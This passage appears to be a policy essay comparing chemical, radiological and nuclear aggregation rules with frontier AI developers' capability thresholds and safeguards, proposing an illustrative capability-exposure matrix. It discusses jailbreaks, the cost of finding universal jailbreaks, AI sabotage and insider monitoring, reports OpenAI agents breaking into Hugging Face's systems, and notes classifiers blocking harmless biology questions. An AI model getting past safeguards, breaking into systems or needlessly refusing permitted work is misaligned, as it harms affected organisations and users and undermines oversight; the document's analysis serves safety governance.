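According to Jones and Nicas, COSHH Essentials assigns a mixture to the hazard group of its most toxic component if that component is above a cut-off concentration. The scheme does not add components together.

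One degreasing solvent in the study was 96.5% 1,1,1-trichloroethane, which is in group B, and 2.5% 1,4-dioxane, a suspected carcinogen in group D. Because the dioxane exceeded its 1% cut-off, the whole mixture went into group D, which lowered the top of the target range from 50 ppm to 0.5 ppm. The scheme also appears to count the volume of the whole mixture, so a 40-litre tank would count as 40 litres of a group D liquid, although only about a litre of it would be dioxane.

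The same solvent would be in group B if it contained 0.9% dioxane. A solvent with several group D ingredients at 0.9% each would also be in group B, unless the supplier's label already accounted for their combined effect. The rule can therefore be much too strict about one minor ingredient and too lax about several.

Jones and Nicas call this approach incompatible with the American sum. It is simple, though, because a small firm needs only the most serious warning on the label and no exposure limits. It also works for group E, where the sum can't be calculated because HSE sets no target to divide by.

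### Radioactive sources stored together

For sources close to each other, the IAEA adds up the activity of each radionuclide, divides it by the D value and adds the results. Caesium-137 has a D value of 0.1 TBq, so the nine sources in the storeroom give:

9 × 0.15 ÷ 0.1 = 13.5

Category 2 starts at 10, so the storeroom is Category 2. Six of the sources would total 9 and stay in Category 3.

The IAEA leaves it to regulators to decide whether to add up sources that are close together. Its examples of closeness are the same room or building in manufacturing and the same enclosure in storage. It also notes that grouping sources in the factory where they are made may have different safety implications from grouping them in use.

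American guidance is more precise. *Radionuclides of Concern*, from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS), describes the NRC's test for adding sources together, which is whether breaching a single barrier, such as a locked storeroom door, would give access to all of them. A locked safe inside the room counts separately. The threshold for extra security is about ten times the D value, or 1 TBq for caesium-137.

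In the document's example, three sources in a room have fractions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. None would need the extra security alone, but they need it together because they total 1.7. Two iridium-192 sources in a locked safe in the same room total 0.75, so they do not need it. If the room and the safe are open at the same time, all the sources count together. Owners should therefore calculate the totals for working hours and for storage, and use the larger. The NRC's current regulations keep the single-barrier test.

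Under this test, a control can lower the hazard class. If the owner of the nine caesium sources locked five in one safe and four in another, the totals would be 0.75 and 0.6, and the extra security requirements would no longer apply while both safes were shut. A second safe makes theft harder, but it does not replace other Category 2 measures such as background checks. It would be better to record the full ratio of 13.5 for the storeroom and count the safes as part of its protection.

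### What to decide before adding

Adding fractions of limits assumes that half the limit of one thing plus half the limit of another does as much harm as the full limit of either. That assumption is reasonable for two solvents that both cause drowsiness. But if one substance irritates the eyes and another damages the liver, each at 0.6 of its limit, the total is 1.2 although neither organ is overexposed. Jones and Nicas report that OSHA's rule applies only to components with similar health effects, but the formula's wording contains no such condition.

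Adding the fractions can also understate the combined risk. Smoking and asbestos together cause far more lung cancer than the sum of their separate effects. Even for radioactive material, the fractions may represent different harms, because inhalation sets the A2 value of one radionuclide and skin contamination sets that of another.

Regulators also have to decide which items to add together. Seveso III counts everything in the area under one operator's control, so a company can't avoid the law by dividing its chlorine between two tanks. However, the sum does not include a neighboring company's stock, even if a fire could reach both sites.

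Time needs a boundary too. OSHA's regulation gives the example of a worker who breathes 150 ppm of a substance for two hours, 75 ppm for two hours and 50 ppm for four:

(2 × 150 + 2 × 75 + 4 × 50) ÷ 8 = 81.25 ppm

The average is below the 100 ppm limit, but the average over the first two hours alone is 50% above it. The right averaging period depends on how long the harm takes to build up.

Adding up small items requires a cutoff below which an item doesn't count, or a factory would have to include every bottle of cleaning fluid. Seveso III excludes a substance if the site has no more than 2% of its qualifying quantity and keeps it where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site. For acute poisoning, the GHS normally excludes ingredients below 1%, unless there is reason to think a smaller amount matters.

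Such exemptions bring back the original problem on a smaller scale. Sixty substances at 2% each would total 1.2, and the operator could ignore them all if they were suitably placed. Capping the combined total of ignored items at, say, 10% of the threshold would prevent this with little extra burden.

In October 2026 the NRC proposed a rule that would change which small quantities of radioactive material people may hold without a licence. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Expanding Exemptions from Materials Licensing* (2026) reports that the new quantities come from a table the NRC developed to decide which containers need a warning label. A hundred containers may be harmful together even if each is harmless alone, so the NRC should also check what happens when people hold many such containers.

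### Roll-up

*Roll-up* means counting several smaller holdings of nuclear material as one larger holding because an adversary could gather them. Suppose two buildings on a US Department of Energy site each hold 1.5 kg of plutonium metal. Each holding is Category II, but the combined 3 kg is Category I.

Under Order 470.7, a site must consider roll-up only when its defined threat can accumulate the material, which means the adversary can move it to a single location and complete the rest of the attack. The Department of Energy bases this judgement on the site's threat results and an analysis of the material. The federal official who approves the site's security plan decides which holdings need a roll-up analysis and how rigorous it must be, and may first consult a committee on material risk.

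This avoids a weakness of simple addition, which treats two vaults at opposite ends of a large site the same as two shelves in one room. But it makes the category depend on the assumed adversary. A site that assumes fewer attackers may conclude that they could reach only one building, which would leave both buildings in Category II. The weaker assumption lowers protection twice, because the site has to meet a lower standard and has to meet it only against a less capable adversary.

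The paragraph on roll-up also does not specify whether the analysis can count existing guards and fences. If it can, the site could use its present security to justify having less. A safer method would first work out the category as if all the material were together, then record any reduction and the assumptions behind it.

### The licensing tests

Adding up the radioactive sources in a storeroom is fairly easy because one owner can see them all. It is harder when someone buys small sources from several suppliers, because each supplier sees only its own sale. GAO tested this kind of purchase three times using fictitious companies.

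In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) obtained a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and altered it. According to GAO's *Nuclear Security*, they then secured agreements to buy devices that contained a dangerous quantity of radioactive material "in aggregate". They did not complete the purchases.

In the following years, the NRC introduced a national database for Category 1 and 2 sources and required suppliers to confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator, or through an online system, before transferring quantities in those categories. Regulators also began to visit unknown applicants before giving them a licence. But in 2008 the NRC decided that replacing some 20,000 paper licences would be impractical and too expensive, according to its *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

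GAO published its next test in 2016, in which one of three fictitious companies obtained a genuine licence. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* confirms that the company ordered two Category 3 quantities that together would have made a Category 2 quantity. The investigators again did not complete the purchase.

In a test reported in GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), investigators used forged licences to buy Category 3 quantities of radioactive material from two suppliers, then refused the deliveries when they arrived. GAO concluded that somebody might be able to obtain a Category 2 quantity by combining such purchases. A third order failed because existing checks identified the licence as fraudulent.

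GAO had recommended stronger checks in a 2016 report, but by 2022 the NRC had not carried out any of the report's recommendations. GAO now asked the NRC to require immediate verification of Category 3 licences and make the licences harder to forge. The NRC reminded suppliers of their duties. It had already begun work on a rule in December 2021, and its staff sped up that work, partly in response to GAO.

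In December 2022, Dorman's *Proposed Rule* (2022) presented the NRC's commissioners with a staff proposal to make suppliers verify a buyer's licence within the seven days before any Category 3 transfer. This would have made it harder to accumulate sources with a false licence, though it would not have added up each buyer's purchases. In March 2024 the commissioners said they were "unable to reach a decision", and NRC's *Radioactive Source Security and Accountability* (2024) announced the end of the rulemaking that April.

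### Burden and false alarms

One argument against adding is the cost, since an owner has to update the total whenever a source arrives, leaves or moves to another room. Dorman estimated that the verification rule would have a net cost of about $23.1 million and justified that cost by benefits that the staff had not given a dollar value. Addition can also overstate the risk, because it may combine harms that do not reinforce each other or sources that nobody is likely to gather in one place. A hospital might then pay for security that its small sources don't need.

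The NRC also has a narrower view of the harm than GAO, which warns that dispersing even a Category 3 quantity could cause billions of dollars of damage. The NRC told The Washington Times (2024) that it still regarded prompt deaths and radiation injuries as the main consequences of concern.

This is a coherent reason to protect a single Category 3 source less strictly, but it is a weak answer to the problem of accumulation. Several of these sources can add up to a Category 2 quantity, which the NRC considers dangerous enough for extra security. That is a reason to consider the total, whether or not one accepts GAO's estimate of economic damage.

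The cost also looks modest if the economic damage does count. The verification rule would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a billion-dollar contamination by about 2.3 percentage points over the period covered by the estimate. Nobody knows whether it would reduce the chance by that much. NRC officials told GAO of 34 thefts and acts of sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk material since 1990, but that count cannot show how likely a successful attack is.

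Regulators can reduce the burden while still adding up the items. A total above the threshold could trigger a check of the buyer's licence or a closer look at the storeroom rather than the full set of Category 2 measures. The NRC's staff planned to ask whether routine sales between established companies needed less frequent verification. Tracking Category 3 sources, as the National Academies recommended, would also let the regulator calculate each buyer's total.

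In April 2026 the NRC proposed dropping several security requirements for the larger quantities, Categories 1 and 2 (*Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2*, 2026). None of the listed changes concerns aggregation, but one would end the weekly check that Category 2 material is still present. A schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) gave 23 November 2026 as the planned date for the final rule.

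The NRC argues that people use many of these sources every day and would notice if one were missing. But the present rule already counts using a source as a check, so it adds little work where sources are used daily. Dropping the rule would mainly save work in places like the storeroom with nine caesium sources, where a missing one could go unnoticed for longer. The NRC could keep the weekly check for sources in storage and still remove most of the paperwork for the rest.

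## How AI developers pair capability levels with safeguards, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have to infer a model's dangerous abilities from tests, expert opinion and experience of its use, whereas an inspector can weigh plutonium or measure the activity of a caesium source. The developers then have to decide what safeguards the model needs. In 2023 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed that developers publish policies for doing this. Twelve developers had published one by the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

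### The borrowed biosafety levels

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023. It modelled its single-label AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on laboratory biosafety levels.

Biosafety uses two scales. A *risk group* from 1 to 4 grades the organism, mainly by how serious a disease it causes and how easily it spreads. A *biosafety level* from 1 to 4 grades the laboratory's equipment, building and working practices. The two numbers often match, but the appropriate biosafety level also depends on the work being done. In the United States, HIV is in risk group 3, yet a laboratory may test patients' blood for it at biosafety level 2. Growing the virus in industrial quantities calls for level 3.

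According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic began in October 2024 to use "ASL" only for a group of safeguards and to grade models by separate *capability thresholds*. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below, saying that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

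### Anthropic's table and its arguments

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been in effect since 8 July 2026. For each threshold, it lists the measures Anthropic plans to take itself and those Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take.

| The threshold: AI that can | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
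| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses; advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
| Carry out sabotage from a position of trust, for example inside an AI company | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
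| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Security research, comprehensive logs, tests of the models' behaviour, outside review | Arguments that cover leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

The ASL-3 protections include *classifiers*, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers, and security for the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic also pays people to find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past the safeguards.

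The middle column works roughly like a fixed table, while the last requires a written argument. Anthropic says that fixed lists of controls for future models proved "overly rigid". This is the usual reason for adopting a performance rule, and the usual weakness of such a rule is that somebody has to judge whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about this and would like third parties to decide. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

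Anthropic also does not promise the measures listed in the last column. It commits to delaying a model that has passed the research threshold if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. It says it may also pause in other circumstances.

The research threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI plausibly accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by Anthropic's measure of computing power and efficiency combined, a doubled pace would give:

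9 × 9 = 81-fold improvement in a year

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold. It based this finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). In a report published a day earlier on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold.

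The two statements are compatible, but they show that this threshold applies to a company's pace as well as to any particular model. A forecast gives earlier warning than results do, but outsiders cannot check it. Zinner reports that Anthropic withheld its forecasts for future models from the public. METR did see an unredacted version of an August report, and calculated from its figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

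### OpenAI's two thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* grades dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until it judges that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical also needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. The rating therefore determines when safeguards are needed, but choosing them is a matter of judgement. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends their level and type.

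The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, scored each model with and without safeguards and allowed release only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower. Fortune (2025) reported the new version as a retreat, because OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models. Some of the difference comes from the change of scale, since a model with dangerous abilities and good safeguards could score medium under the old release rule but high under the new one. The new rating describes the model better. Fortune also reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. This is harder to defend, because a rival's release does not improve the safeguards.

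*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objected that the framework barely addressed how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI had also not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. This became urgent in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and its next model approached the Critical threshold. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

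OpenAI has already changed its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes *safety cases*, written arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outsiders. At each stage, OpenAI considers whether the protections are enough for the model's capabilities and access.

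Access plays much the same role here as exposure potential in chemical safety. A model that trains in a sealed system with no live internet connection can do less damage than the same model on an employee's computer. OpenAI has added something like the second axis of a matrix, but it has not published a table that sets controls for each combination of capability and access.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

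Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), dated 17 April, is built around *critical capability levels*, the points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The definition therefore excludes the effect of added controls. Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels" in some areas, according to an update to Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement of the previous version.

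The 2025 versions recommend a level of security for the model weights for each critical capability, which is close to a fixed table. For deployment, the company relies on a written argument called a safety case. According to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises company policies, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release of a model with a critical capability.

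Approval by a named body is a stricter requirement than a promise to use appropriate safeguards, but that body is part of the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, welcomes the tracked levels and a new, stricter security standard called Security Level 2+. It criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability, a criticism that also applies to OpenAI's rule.

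### Strict safeguards for an uncertain rating

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model needed them. The relevant threshold, then called CBRN-3, covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its report on the decision, Anthropic said Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model on some proxy tests of this ability.

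Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of the time, the weaker ASL-2 safeguards were enough only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. A model that might be close to it got the stricter safeguards while testing continued. NIOSH is similarly cautious about missing data when it assigns chemicals to bands. Anthropic also wanted to develop and refine the protections before they were required.

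Separate scales for capabilities and safeguards made it easy to record that Opus 4 had strict safeguards while its capability rating was unsettled. Under the single scale of 2023, Anthropic would have had to call Opus 4 an ASL-3 model to give it ASL-3 protections. Some commentators still described it as an ASL-3 model after the scales were separated.

### CB-1, CB-2 and the same safeguards

Anthropic's reports on new models label the first two thresholds in the current policy CB-1 and CB-2. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two versions of one model with different safeguards. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions found that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company held this judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor.

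In 2025 uncertainty about a threshold led to stricter safeguards, but in 2026 it did not. The current policy has no equivalent of the earlier requirement to show that a model is well below the threshold. Crossing CB-2 would change Anthropic's recommendation for the industry more than its own plan. The recommendation would probably mean security at about level 4 of the five defined by RAND, an American research institute, while the company plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for a wider set of uses. Because its plan falls well short of its recommendation, a mistaken rating might make only a modest difference to what Anthropic does.

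The boundary is also vague. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the November model had not reached CB-2 but asks what result would have shown that it had. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The increase in days suggests rapid progress, but the low feasibility scores suggest that the model is still far from replacing an expert. Anthropic has to weigh these results by judgement, and a reader cannot tell how much higher either figure would have to be for a model to reach CB-2.

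Developers can also change safeguards while the model stays the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks on the model by about 85% in August. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and the filters still barred work such as virology and toxicology. The cut is a good result if nearly all the removed blocks were false alarms, but the percentage doesn't show whether they were.

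### A Critical model on general sale

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. The company soon paused its largest planned training run of one type while it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

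OpenAI began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full capabilities. The framework's most serious rating thus led to two sets of controls for one model, depending on the user.

This seems a reasonable use of the rating, provided the refusals withstand attempts to get around them. Timing is the harder problem, because a developer can fully rate a model only after training much of it, whereas a drum of solvent arrives already labelled. OpenAI could therefore break its rule on safeguards during development before anyone knew the rule applied. Acting on "cannot rule out" more than three weeks before the final rating reduced that risk but did not remove it.

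OpenAI has also held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards, so factors other than a high capability rating can stop a release.

### Standards that change as a model arrives

Anthropic amended its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it launched Opus 4. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The amendment extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had compromised. Critics objected that Anthropic had narrowed the standard just as it was about to apply, and that outsiders could not tell whether the company would have met the old one.

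Anthropic argued that the danger from biological and similar weapons came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak that works on almost any request was more likely to cause this than theft. It judged that employees added little to the risk because few would be able to steal the weights. It said the threat from automated research came mainly from sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not require theft of the model.

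The argument about jailbreaks is plausible but incomplete, because one insider who published the weights could give everyone an unguarded copy that Anthropic could not withdraw. If such a leak is unlikely, leaving insiders out might still be justified, but as with the weapons that the NRC dropped from its design basis threat, it would be better for the company to say openly that it accepts the remaining risk.

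Anthropic has since addressed insiders again, recommending that developers at the research threshold guard against malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive. Anthropic found in November 2026 that it had reached that threshold itself. Its company plan includes logs and AI monitoring to detect worrying behaviour by insiders, but it does not promise to meet the full recommendation.

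The February 2026 rewrite drew a broader version of the complaint. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays the charge that Anthropic abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Anthropic replies that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, considers it better to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

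Revisions do not always reduce the burden on the company. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed the research threshold so that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not meet it, even if AI was making that progress much faster than it would otherwise be. Four months later the company declared the threshold met anyway. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it then raised the standards for its next training run and moved the start from November to January.

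Anthropic publishes a changelog and marked-up comparisons of most versions, so anyone can see when the wording changed. But in May 2025, the public could not tell whether the company's security met the earlier wording on the day it changed. An outside auditor could have checked that and published a yes or no without revealing details of the defences.

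## A two-axis scheme for AI built from these rules

AI developers' policies grade capabilities and safeguards separately, but people inside each company mostly decide how strict the safeguards for a given capability should be. Chemical and nuclear regulators have written rules for matching controls to hazards. A similar rule for AI would also have to cover who can use a model and who might try to misuse it.

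### Existing proposals

GovAI's 2026 technical report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, comes closest to such a rule. Developers have no agreed way to judge whether their safeguards work or how much stricter those safeguards should become as models improve. GovAI asks developers to report how their safeguards perform on shared tests, how often they block harmless requests, how easily people can bypass them, and what the model can do after they are bypassed.

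GovAI wants a separate judgement for each major way of offering a model, because customers may get the same model with different safeguards. It also asks developers to specify how they will tighten safeguards as a model becomes more helpful within one capability tier. It recommends trusted-access programmes for vetted researchers, with extra oversight wherever a developer relaxes restrictions on the model itself.

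The report also sketches composite *safeguard levels*. A level would combine the results for all the protections around a model, including access controls and monitoring after release, to help judge whether they are adequate against different kinds of attacker. Most current evaluations test only the safeguards on the model itself, so evaluators would have to develop many of the required tests. GovAI calls the framework preliminary, and the report has not had formal peer review.

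Other proposals contain parts of such a scheme. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, bases access on the tool's risk and the user's legitimacy. The technology company G42 has one set of levels for deployment measures and another for security measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that G42 defines its first three deployment levels in detail but not the fourth, which covers the greatest danger.

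*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological capability tests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a safeguard benchmark that scores whether a model refuses dangerous biology questions and still answers safe ones. If the benchmark scored only refusals, a model that refused everything would get the best score.

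### Building the scheme

The scheme below is an illustration. No developer or regulator uses it, and its numbers only show how the parts could fit together.

Evaluators first give the model a capability grade in each domain, such as biology or cybersecurity.

| Grade | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no significant help towards a catastrophe |
| 1 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to do known kinds of harm |
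| 2 | Replaces the rare experts needed for new kinds of harm |

In biology, grades 1 and 2 correspond roughly to Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. Safeguards do not lower the grade. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly defines capability thresholds by the risk a model may pose without effective mitigation.

Evaluators test the model with its safeguards off and at its highest reasoning effort. NTI (2026) warns that testing at "high" instead of "max" reasoning effort can change a model's score, and that developers do not always report the setting. If two grades are plausible, the higher one applies.

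The wording of a grade also affects which models it covers. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites Anthropic's admission that an earlier wording of CB-2 about "significant help", taken "at face value", would already cover many models. Whether a model can replace a scarce expert is a narrower question, but it can't be settled with a single test. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology test on which experts averaged 0.221, yet biology experts who worked with the model rated its usefulness at a median of only 2 out of 4, according to Anthropic.

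The next step is an exposure band, based on who can use the model:

- **Band 1:** organisations that the developer has vetted.
- **Band 2:** anyone, through servers that the developer controls.
- **Band 3:** anyone, on their own computers, because the developer has released the weights.

Tools need their own rule so that nobody counts them as both capability and exposure. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that AI agents can already select and operate several kinds of biological software, much of it openly available. The capability test includes software that any user could connect. Equipment that only the developer or a partner can supply, such as an automated laboratory, counts as exposure and raises the required safeguards by one tier, to a maximum of tier 4.

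Each safeguard tier names the adversary it must defeat.

| Tier | Safeguards | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal training and routine checks for abuse | None specified |
| 2 | Tier 1, plus detailed logs, staff who review suspicious use, and fast suspension of accounts | A dishonest employee of a vetted organisation, or someone with a stolen account |
| 3 | Tier 2, plus classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen, and rewards for reporting ways around them | The same people, and a skilled outsider with a stated budget and many accounts |
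| 4 | Whatever an independent reviewer accepts in writing; no deployment before then | The reviewer specifies one |

A matrix then joins capability and exposure to the tier.

| Capability grade | Vetted users | Public access | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

User vetting counts only toward the exposure band, because also counting it as a tier 2 safeguard would credit the same check twice. If the vetting lapses, the deployment moves to band 2 and needs stricter safeguards.

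Security against theft of the weights should depend on the capability grade alone, as in a fixed table. A thief with a copy can run the model without any safeguards, regardless of who the developer's customers were.

### One model in three uses

The table applies the scheme to a model with grade 1 in biology.

| | Public access with classifiers | Vetted access with fewer restrictions | Released weights |
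|---|---|---|---|
| Capability grade | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exposure band | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Required tier | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Main protection | Classifiers block dangerous exchanges | Staff review logs and suspend accounts | None that the developer can enforce |

If a vetted laboratory wanted the model to run its automated equipment, the required tier would rise from 2 to 3, but the model's grade would stay the same.

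*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that monitoring, output screening and the power to revoke access all depend on the developer controlling the deployment. A tier 4 reviewer deciding whether to release a model's weights would therefore have to judge the model as if it had no safeguards. The reviewer should normally refuse to release a grade 1 model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies if the decision is wrong.

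Anthropic's paired releases are a real example of public and vetted access. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its capabilities and gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Two months later, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for everyone, with safeguards that passed some queries to a weaker model and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

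Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes a September release with the same arrangement. The two versions have the same weights, so they have the same capability grade. Fable 5.1 fits tier 3, with real-time classifiers and a bug bounty. Vetted life scientists can get Mythos 5.1 with relaxed biology safeguards, although eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that access was initially limited to certain US organisations.

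Even two names do not cover every configuration. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use the product, but it does not give them free use of the model. Anthropic's report describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. Assessing each configuration separately, as GovAI recommends, would help prevent such confusion.

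Mythos 5.1 also shows a gap in the three-grade scale. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but still restricted access to some advanced biology research, as it had for Mythos 5. This seems prudent for a model near the CB-2 threshold. If developers followed GovAI's advice on tightening safeguards within a tier, they would decide on such restrictions before seeing a model's results.

### Expert review as the last resort

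COSHH Essentials sends the hardest cases to an expert, and a firm that cannot find one might do nothing. Tier 4 avoids this by barring the developer from deploying the model until an independent reviewer agrees. The decision must also specify the safeguards, so that outsiders can tell one tier 4 deployment from another.

The launch of Fable 5 suggests what happens without an agreed reviewer. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recounts that US officials feared people could get around the model's safeguards and passed on their concerns informally. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives Anthropic's report, customers lost access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after the launch, following a US export-control directive. A reviewer with agreed tests might have settled the doubts before the launch, or limited the suspension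 to the version that caused them.

### Whether refusals may lower the grade

Nuclear rules let intense radiation lower a material's category. The AI equivalent would be to give a model a lower capability grade because it refuses dangerous requests. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) gives a good reason not to do this: safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities, and *fine-tuning* (further training on selected examples) can undo that change.

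*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) nevertheless recommends combining refusals and capability in one measure, a "yellow line" for biology that includes scores for hazardous knowledge and a refusal rate of at least 80% on two sets of questions. Both figures are useful, but if they produce a single rating, a developer could presumably improve it by training the model to refuse more, and the rating would be wrong once somebody removed the refusals.

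Refusals can also make a grade too low, because a model that declines a test question looks less capable than it is. Anthropic found this problem in several biological tests of Mythos 5.1 and took some of the scores from an earlier version without harmlessness safeguards, though even that version occasionally refused.

Removing dangerous knowledge is a stronger basis for a lower grade. Developers can filter it out of the training data or try to erase it after training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may be able to reverse the erasure with modest effort, and that a model may infer missing facts from harmless ones. The grade should fall only after a well-equipped team has tried and failed to restore the ability by fine-tuning. Similarly, a sealed capsule gets a higher limit under the transport rules only after it has passed its tests.

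Having safeguards in place can also lead a developer to explain a grade less fully. Anthropic says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the matching safeguards are already in place. Whether the model has crossed it may matter little for Anthropic's own release decision, but anyone assessing what stolen weights could do still needs the grade and the reasons for it.

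### Stating the adversary

CB-1 refers to people with basic technical backgrounds. The model would help these people, but someone else could defeat the safeguards for them, such as a skilled programmer who finds a jailbreak and publishes it. The adversary in tier 3 therefore needs a separate description, covering skills, budget, time and number of accounts, as a design basis threat describes the attackers a site must stop. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes profiling attackers before a developer releases a model's weights.

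One measurable target is the cost of getting past a model's safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of using random search to find a *universal jailbreak*, which works across many dangerous requests. When testers find none, it gives a statistical lower limit for that cost.

A limit of this kind can sound more reassuring than it is. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and testers make 6,000 independent attempts without success. They can be about 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below 3 ÷ 6,000, or 1 in 2,000. The average cost of a jailbreak is then at least:

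$10 × 2,000 = $20,000

But an attacker with exactly $20,000 could make 2,000 attempts. If the chance really is 1 in 2,000, the attacker's chance of finding at least one jailbreak is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To show with the same confidence that this attacker has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 117,000 failed attempts, costing nearly $1.2 million. A rule that specifies a budget must therefore also specify an acceptable chance that the attacker succeeds.

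### Adding up accounts and models

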